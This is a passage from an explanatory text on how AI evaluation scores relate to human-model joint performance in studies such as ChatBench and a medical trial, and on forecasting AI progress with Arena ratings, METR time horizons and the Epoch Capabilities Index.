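Developers can also train models to wait until they have enough information to answer. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) describes rewarding a model both for right answers and for holding back when it can't yet answer. *Found in Conversation* (2026) uses a model's own behaviour on complete prompts to teach it what to answer once it has all the information, and separately trains it to wait until then. The paper reports tests on five models and concludes that the loss from incomplete requests is "largely closeable". But the simulated user in those tests was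 cooperative and never took anything back, so the result may not hold for someone who gives the wrong contract date in the first message and corrects it in the fourth.

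## Does a task score hold when a person asks the questions?

Most of the multi-turn tests used language models to play the user. A real person may describe the task badly, overlook a right answer or catch a wrong one. Researchers who study people using models therefore need to measure three things on the same questions: how often the model is right alone, how often the person is right alone, and how often the person is right after using the model (joint performance).

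Suppose the company's staff ask a chat model for termination dates in their own words and copy the answers into a spreadsheet. Their joint accuracy depends on how often the model gives the right date in these conversations (r), how often the staff then record it (k), and how often they record the right date when the model hasn't given it (c):

joint accuracy = r × k + (1 − r) × c

A model that finds 95% of the dates with a tester's prompt might find only 80% with the staff's prompts. If the staff record 95% of the right dates they receive and find 30% of the others themselves, the joint accuracy of staff and model is (0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.30), or 82%. This calculation uses the model's accuracy with the staff's prompts, not its test score.

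### The same questions for models, people and pairs

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took all three measurements on 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement, and had passed two rounds of error checks. The main study had 650 paid participants in the United States. Each answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The main study and two pilot studies produced 7,336 conversations in total, but the results below come only from the main study.

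The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two conditions for the nine chatbot questions. In the answer-first condition, people attempted each question alone before they could use the chatbot. In the direct condition, they could use it immediately. Everyone had to send at least one message per question, and nobody could copy and paste the question text. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

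Chang and colleagues also tested each model alone, 50 times per question. In the letter-only format, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the free-text format, the model received only the question and options, and GPT-4o extracted the final answer from its reply. The table gives the percentage of right answers. The joint results are from the direct condition, and the letter-only results are from prompts that included five examples.

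| Model and subject | Model alone, letter | Model alone, free text | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary mathematics | 74 | 99 | 78 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, high school mathematics | 49 | 85 | 41 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 44 | 73 | 28 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 96 | 97 | 55 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 80 | 72 | 73 | 79 |
| Llama, elementary mathematics | 43 | 88 | 81 | 86 |
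| Llama, high school mathematics | 30 | 64 | 45 | 62 |
| Llama, college mathematics | 30 | 41 | 40 | 46 |
| Llama, physics | 57 | 62 | 46 | 67 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 31 | 49 | 79 | 72 |

Letter-only scores differed from joint accuracy, the accuracy people achieved with a model, by 21 percentage points on average, and free-text scores differed by 10. Much of this improvement probably comes from mathematics, where a model limited to one letter can't write out its working. For GPT-4o, free-text scores were still 7 to 21 points higher than joint accuracy in every subject except moral scenarios.

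The free-text scores also exaggerated the difference between the two models. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but people using GPT-4o led people using Llama by only 9 points in the direct condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. The formula helps explain why. It can be rearranged to give joint accuracy as c + r × (k − c), so a gap in r is multiplied by k − c. If people accept 90% of the right answers they receive, and get half of the questions right when they don't receive one, a 25-point gap between models becomes a 10-point gap between their users. Chang and colleagues suggest that someone choosing a model might then reasonably prefer a small one that runs on the user's device.

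Predictions for individual questions were poor. Free-text accuracy correlated with joint accuracy at only about 0.45, whereas two samples of the same quantity would have correlated at about 0.9. Adding people's accuracy when working alone raised the correlation to 0.63 at best.

### How people lost answers and caught errors

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Only 34% resembled the benchmark, meaning the person restated the question almost exactly and submitted the model's answer.

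People using a model sometimes got a question wrong even though the model alone had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts. This happened in more than 300 conversations with GPT-4o. In 36% of them, the model gave the right answer but the person submitted a different one. In 43% the model gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. The person's opening message was often the cause. In 69% of these failures, it didn't closely restate the question, and a common mistake was to ask something related but leave out a fact that the calculation needed.

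People also correctly answered some questions that the model had got right in fewer than 10% of its solo attempts. In these cases, GPT-4o had given the right answer during the conversation 49% of the time, and Llama 43%. The person's wording had apparently helped, and in about one case in ten the model started with a wrong or unclear answer and corrected it later. When the model never gave the right answer, people chose it without the model's help, though some must have guessed, since there were only four options.

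The answer-first condition gives the clearest measure of the net effect, because each person answered the same question twice, first alone and then with the chatbot. People corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, someone who gets 56% right alone would get about 74% right with help.

The ban on copying and pasting probably made the losses larger than they would be in an office. Chang and colleagues banned it to imitate someone who has a question in mind but no text to paste, and they treat the free-text score as an estimate of what pasting would achieve. The ban is reasonable for a student wondering about physics, but an employee with a contract on the screen would normally upload it, so little information about the contract would be lost.

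### Does a pair do better than the model alone?

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyses answers from 667 ChatBench participants, using a statistical model that separates question difficulty from each person's ability. It estimates that using Llama raised people's accuracy by 16 points and using GPT-4o raised it by 24. It also reports that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which contradicts most of the table above.

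The results conflict because GPT-4o's score alone depends on the answer format. Riedl and Weidmann put GPT-4o's accuracy alone at 71% and Llama's at 39%. These are ChatBench's letter-only scores, averaged across subjects and weighted by the number of questions in each. The same weighting gives 87% for GPT-4o answering in free text and 78% for people who used it directly. People using GPT-4o therefore scored higher than the model did when it could answer only with a letter, but lower than it did when it could write freely.

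People using Llama did score higher than either alone, with 69% compared with 64% for Llama in free text and 61% for people without help. But nearly all of their lead over Llama came from moral scenarios, where people did at least as well without help. In mathematics and physics, people using Llama scored about the same as Llama alone. The combination did better overall mainly because people and Llama were strong in different subjects, and people often knew not to follow Llama on moral questions.

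Riedl and Weidmann's other main result, which doesn't depend on the answer format, is that skill at working with a chatbot only partly overlapped with skill at answering the questions alone. The correlation between the two was 0.34, or 0.64 in a group whose solo ability they measured with six questions instead of three. People whose prompts took more account of the information the chatbot had and needed also tended to do better with it. However, a language model rated the prompts, and the researchers didn't vary this skill experimentally, so the ratings may reflect something else, such as a general talent for writing clear requests.

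The same analysis was applied to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received a recommendation and an explanation from an AI system but could not reply to it. On every question where the advice was wrong, people who received it did worse than people who didn't. Wrong advice can therefore lower c, the chance that a person gets the answer unaided, and testing the person alone won't measure this effect.

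People may add little to what a strong model can do alone. *ChatBench*'s questions were mostly easy for GPT-4o in free text, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes 122 low-confidence questions from nine data sets. With the most effective form of assistance, people got 38.3% of these right, while the AI alone got 37.7%.

### Ten medical scenarios at home

The largest medical study of this kind found a much greater loss. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK were asked to imagine having a medical problem at home. Unlike the disputed ChatGPT Health test, this trial let people describe the problem in their own words.

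Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. Participants received one or two scenarios each. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

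| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

The control group's figures come from *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a heise news report on the trial. Access to a model made no significant difference to the course of action people chose, and people with a model were less likely than those without one to name a relevant condition.

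The drop from 94.9% to below 34.5% needs careful interpretation because a response counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition. This rule favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to choose exactly one of five options. Accuracy on that choice fell by about 13 points when people used the models, which is still a large drop for advice about whether to go to hospital.

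### Where the medical conversations failed

GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, compared with more than 90% for each model when it received the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the person's first message left out important information in 16. In seven of those, the person supplied more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model.

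The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Even if every relevant condition in their final answers came from the model, people using GPT-4o kept at most 53% of its relevant suggestions (34.5 divided by 65.7). The models gave people little help in choosing among the suggestions, which averaged 2.21 per conversation. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were right, compared with 38.7% of those people finally listed, so people did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

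The models made their own mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The models correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended that someone in Britain call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

### Could an exam or a simulated patient have predicted this?

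Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They tested the models on 236 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

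The researchers then ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient instead of a human participant. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, considerably better than real people. They also behaved too uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in either all ten conversations or none. How hard a scenario was for them was only weakly related to how hard it was for people, and for naming conditions the two were unrelated.

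Training a simulator on real conversations can improve its predictions. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate ChatBench participants and tested it on new questions. The correlation between simulated and real joint accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for conversations with Llama. But Llama's free-text score alone already had a correlation of 0.61 with real joint accuracy, so the trained simulator added very little.

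### What has changed since 2024?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now more than two years old. They say newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether users would benefit. A better medical exam score could hardly help with naming conditions, since the old models already succeeded 94.9% of the time when given a full description. To help users more, newer models would have to ask better questions and make their advice easier to follow. There is some sign that models are getting better at asking questions, since GPT-5.5 asked for missing facts more often than GPT-5 in the hospital incident test described earlier.

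Vague opening messages are still a problem. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (July 2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues gave three recent models four cases that began with messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask first reduced this to none, but didn't ensure that the models asked the right questions. In one case, a patient who was vomiting had missed an insulin injection, and even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. The experiment identifies a weakness, but four cases are far too few to estimate how often such failures occur, and because the patients' messages were scripted, it doesn't measure how well a person and a model perform together.

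Studies of real conversations can use larger samples, but they compare models less reliably. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines 15,555 health conversations from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The share that posed a high risk rose with each generation of models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. But people were not assigned to models at random. As they came to trust ChatGPT more, they may have brought it more serious problems, which would raise the high-risk share even if the advice was improving.

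None of this repeats the Oxford trial with the models of late 2026. The trial's result is good evidence that a high score alone doesn't guarantee useful advice, but we can infer little from it about how much today's models help patients.

### Trials where assistance helped, and one where it made little difference

Other randomised comparisons have found large benefits. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed written cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, compared with none of the students without it.

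Medical students, unlike most of the Oxford participants, know which findings matter and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits. They also had much more to gain, because few of them could recognise the rare diseases involved. The Oxford scenarios covered common conditions, on which people with a search engine already did fairly well.

Novices can also benefit from language models when the task is to produce an answer on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

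The result was different in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked on a set of biology tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core tasks, not a significant difference. Because so few people completed them, the results are compatible with anything from a large disadvantage for those with models to a success rate 2.6 times as high. These models had outscored experts on some written biology tests, so a reader of those scores alone would probably have expected a clear benefit.

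### When to measure the model and when to measure the pair

How well people perform with a model can't be calculated from the model's accuracy on its own, or vice versa. A company whose software sends each contract to a model and stores the date it returns needs to know only the model's accuracy. If employees will ask for the dates in their own words, the company needs to test employees using the model.

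That second test should include a group working without the model. Without its control group, the Oxford trial could not have shown that people were better at naming conditions when they used their usual sources. A company comparing two models should also give each to a separate group of employees, since a large difference in benchmark scores may correspond to a small difference in their work.

The relevant test of whether a model could help someone do harm pairs the model with the kind of person the assessor is worried about. A trial with novices provides little evidence about what an expert could do with the same model.

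Both measurements matter when a company decides whether a lawyer should check the model's dates. Suppose the lawyer corrects half of the wrong dates but also changes 3% of the right ones. With a model that is 80% accurate, the lawyer fixes 10 dates in every 100 and spoils 2.4, so accuracy rises to 87.6%. With a model that is 95% accurate, the same lawyer fixes 2.5 and spoils 2.85, so the dates would be slightly more accurate without the check.

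## Which kind of score gives the better forecast of progress?

A company whose contract test shows that today's models are not quite accurate enough may want to know how accurate next year's will be. Forecasters usually answer by extending a trend, so the forecast depends on which score they use. In 2025, Pimpale and colleagues, whose comparison of simple and optimised scaffolds was described earlier, predicted results on single-task tests first from Arena ratings and then from a summary of other tests.

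### From a release date to a test score

With Arena ratings, the method has two steps. The first fits a straight line through the ratings of the best models at each date and extends it into the future. The second fits an S-shaped curve that turns a rating into a benchmark score:

rating = a + b × (release date)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + d × rating)))

The second step needs a curve because a score can't exceed 100%. Suppose the best model is rated 1,300 and scores 30%, the best rating rises by 120 points a year, and every 60 points doubles the odds of solving a problem. After one year the odds have doubled twice and the score is 63%. The score is 87% after two years and 96% after three. The rating rises at a constant speed, but the score gains 33 points in the first year and only 9 in the third.

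The other predictor is the first principal component of benchmark scores, or PC-1. Given many models' scores on many tests, PC-1 is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If the scores on all the tests rise and fall together, this sum is close to an ordinary average. PC-1 resembles the factor analysis described earlier but gives each model a single number. In earlier research that Pimpale and colleagues cite, it captured about 80% of the variation in scores.

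They compared the methods by backtesting, which means fitting each method to older models and checking its predictions for newer ones. They used 38 models that had both Arena ratings and scores on six tests, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and calculated PC-1 without the test they were predicting. The table gives the typical error for the best models at each date, where 0.10 is a miss of 10 percentage points.

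| Intermediate measure | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Arena rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Adding either score to the release date gave a better forecast than the date alone. PC-1, which summarizes the tests, did slightly better than the Arena rating, which is based on votes. The difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be chance, since few models were the best of their time and some of the test periods lasted only two months. PC-1 also had an advantage because it came from tests much like the ones it was used to predict. The Arena rating did surprisingly well for a measure of what people like in a chat reply.

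Pimpale and colleagues used Arena ratings for their real forecasts anyway, for the practical reason that almost every leading model had one.

### The forecasts for January 2026

They forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with an optimised one. When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark in February 2026, the highest was 80.9%. The higher forecast was about 6 points too high, a good result for a prediction made about a year ahead. A forecast of no progress beyond the 62.2% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached with the best public scaffold would have been 19 points too low.

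The forecast was too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had expected it to be too low. Their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer, which became large soon afterwards. Faulty benchmark problems may partly explain the error. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16.4% of the 500 problems are faulty, so a model that solved only the sound problems would score at most 83.6%, but the forecast curve assumed a ceiling of 100%. To reach 87%, a model would have had to pass some of the faulty tests, perhaps because it had seen the answers in training.

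Other forecasters were also too optimistic about this benchmark. According to a commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), the scenario *AI 2027* required a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

The remaining forecasts are harder to check. Pimpale and colleagues predicted 55% on Cybench with a simple scaffold and 66% with a better one, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research on which a human expert scores 1. The 54%, 55% and 0.73 forecasts apply only to agents with little elicitation, so they can't be checked against a developer's headline score, which usually comes from a better set-up. The 66% forecast is also a weak test of the method, since few engineers had tried to optimise for Cybench. Their central forecast for when an agent would match the experts on RE-Bench was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August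 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

A forecast of one benchmark's score can't reach far ahead, because the benchmark stops being useful once models solve most of it. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2035, because tests hard enough for them don't exist yet.

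Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a scale that doesn't run out in the same way. They work at METR, which had experienced professionals attempt a range of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and recorded how long each one took. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks several times, and a program marks the results. The agent succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. In its simplest form,

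chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the task's length in human time and k sets how quickly success falls. At t = h the chance is 50%, and h is the model's 50% time horizon.

GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, and the same forum thread gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These give a k of about 0.815, so the curve predicts success on 78% of half-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty and has little to do with how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

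The horizon also doesn't show whether a model can do a particular task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast is the horizon growing?

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they thought growth might have sped up in 2024. Later estimates confirm that it did.

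| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information. METR obtained this figure with a new set of tasks, including much longer ones, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

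Even specialists have extended this trend too cautiously. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below 40 hours, about one working week. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about three weeks later, and by March Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

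Most of the forecast error comes from the choice of doubling time. Starting from 5 hours, doubling every seven months gives 16 hours after a year, while doubling every 3.6 months gives 50. In January, a forecaster had only a handful of recent models to judge whether the faster pace would last. The 3.6-month figure also benefits from hindsight, so matching 2026 doesn't show that it will hold in 2027.

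### Problems with the time horizon

The original tasks also became too easy to measure the strongest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 solved so many of the hardest tasks that the 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR staff urged people to treat the latest figures with caution, and staff member David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026, METR began warning that any figure above 16 hours on this set was unreliable.

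Small analytical choices also matter more near the ceiling. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects short and long tasks alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The growth rate is therefore much more certain than any single horizon. This would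 not hold if METR had recruited stronger people for harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally hard for the models. A model whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. They do not dispute the exponential trend, and their own measure of ability, which doesn't use human time as its unit, rises almost exactly like METR's original line. But they see no reason to expect the same regularity beyond the 30 hours that the tasks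 now cover.

Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to its difficulty. METR found only a weak link between the two in questions about videos, and later researchers found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR also does not count work as one long task if many people or many copies of a model could split it. This rules out a thousand one-hour problems, or a search for a few items in a huge amount of material. In the contract example, finding termination dates in 10,000 contracts would take a lawyer months, but by METR's definition it is a task of a few minutes repeated 10,000 times.

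### Clean tasks and real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can mark them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best when marking is automatic, so developers can train models most effectively on tasks like these. Models may therefore improve faster on these tasks than on others.

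The November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that depend on judgement, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of these designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of press coverage. METR's ratings on such tasks still improved, from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5, but two verbal grades are not enough to project a trend.

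*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a much stronger criticism, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam estimates that the best models should have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for real internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The ratios are uncertain because Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from another index rather than taking it from METR's tests, and because employees may give a model jobs that are impossible or depend on knowledge it hasn't received. Naam discusses both the choice of index and the impossible tasks. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire with little context, not for someone who knows the project. Even so, only an enormous error in the reconstruction would close a gap of more than a hundredfold. The horizon is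 a reasonable basis for forecasting how models will do on tasks like METR's, but a poor one for forecasting the length of real assignments they can complete.

### Joining tests of different difficulty

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, takes a different approach to the ceiling problem by replacing tests that have become too easy with harder ones, while keeping all scores on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which treats every score as the result of a model's ability and a test's difficulty. ADeLe does something similar, but it uses a language model to rate difficulty, while the index estimates difficulty from the scores.

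Two models that never took the same test can be compared through a third model that took both of their tests. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test at its own level, 73% on one 10 points easier, and 95% on one 30 points easier. An old model scored 73% on an old test, so it is 10 points above that test. A second model scored 95% on the old test and 50% on a new one. It is 30 points above the old test and level with the new one, so the new test is 30 points harder. A recent model scored 73% on the new test, so it is 10 points above the new test, 40 above the old test, and 30 above the old model.

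In practice the program fits all the abilities and difficulties at once. Only differences between scores are meaningful, as with Arena ratings, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations that uses the index, reports that the index draws on tests of coding, mathematics, work as an agent, knowledge and writing. The audit repeated its analysis with Arena ratings and with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, and for two of its main hypotheses all three scales gave results in the same direction. The choice of scale may therefore not matter much over the large gaps between old and new models.

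The index is attractive for forecasting because the best models' ability has risen along roughly a straight line, even though the calculation doesn't use release dates. The line may have become steeper recently. METR examined Anthropic's progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

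"Twice as fast" also depends on the units. Nguyen and Fithian observe that a point on the index has no everyday meaning, whereas an hour of human work does. The index can show that the latest gain was as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but a company would still have to work out what that implies for its own tasks. Faults in its tests also affect the index, so if models have memorised the answers to several of them, their estimated ability will be too high.

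### Forecasting a conversation

People also forecast when AI will succeed in conversation, most often by passing a Turing test, in which judges exchange messages with people and a machine and try to tell them apart. The forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* in 2022. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants (one of them, if there are five). All the humans have to be trying to make the AI fail, which makes the test harder than that threshold may suggest.

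Short tests are much easier to pass. In five-minute tests that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its prompt told it to play a particular kind of person. The Metaculus question requires longer conversations and informed judges, who have the time and knowledge to look for a model's weak points.

In October 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. An earlier version had a median of February 2029. The number of forecasters had risen only from 171 to 175 in between, so the stability may reflect a lack of attention as much as a considered view.

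Other questions of this kind have worked less well. Metaculus once asked when the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, would award its silver medal, and resolved the question as ambiguous. On the play-money site Manifold, traders in *AGI When?* bet on when an AI will be able to pass a high-quality adversarial test. The market's expected year was 2032 in December 2025 and 2046 in May 2026. Nothing that happened in AI in those five months would justify a 14-year delay, so the change probably has more to do with the trading or with doubts about how the market will resolve.

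A Turing test question gives forecasters little to extrapolate, because the answer stays "no" until somebody organises a suitable test and an AI passes it, whereas a benchmark score can rise from 30% to 63% to 87%. The result also depends on things that have little to do with usefulness. A model that solves a hard equation in two seconds reveals that it is a machine, and developers train their assistants to say that they are AI. A model could become far better at finding termination dates without getting any closer to passing.

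### Fast on one measure, slow on another

Progress in the six months from August 2025 looks slow or fast depending on the measure, even within software. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 75% to 80.9%. The longest time horizon on METR's tasks rose fivefold, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, but even the low end of its interval is more than double the earlier figure. The best SWE-bench Verified score was close to the maximum that the benchmark's sound problems allowed, while METR's tasks still left some room for improvement.

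Chat ratings can differ just as much from other measures of performance. In the earlier example, a model that made a fifth as many errors as its rival led by only 14 rating points if voters noticed one error in five. In RSI Arena, by contrast, one model gained 172 rating points but only 4 points of benchmark progress.

Pimpale and colleagues see an advantage in Arena ratings because the formula sets no maximum, whereas PC-1 reaches a ceiling once models have solved all the tests in it. But a rating can keep rising without better answers to hard questions if voters choose among the leading models mostly by style, as the close ratings of November 2026 suggest.

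This affects the second step of their method, which turns a rating into a test score. In the example with 120 rating points a year, suppose half of the first year's gain came from warmer, longer replies. The method would still predict 63%, but the real score would be about 46%. A change in the scale causes a similar error. Arena made style control its default in May 2025, after Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their line, so comparing that line with the current default ratings mixes two scales. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and interpret a forecast rating as a position relative to the models of their own time.

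Their good backtest results also came from models of widely varying quality. Across those 38 models, Arena ratings and PC-1 shared 74% of their variation (a correlation of 0.86). The link is much weaker among the leading models of late 2026, for the reasons given earlier, so a model's Arena rating would now be a poor basis for predicting its coding score.

Trends in test results are the better basis for forecasting performance on checkable tasks, as long as models can still score higher on the tests. The company with the contracts can measure such a trend by running its own test on each new generation of models. If three generations score 60%, 75% and 86%, the odds of a right answer have roughly doubled each time, and the next generation should score about 92%. With only 50 contracts, however, each score has a typical random error of 5 to 7 points, so a useful forecast requires a larger test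 than a first choice between models does.
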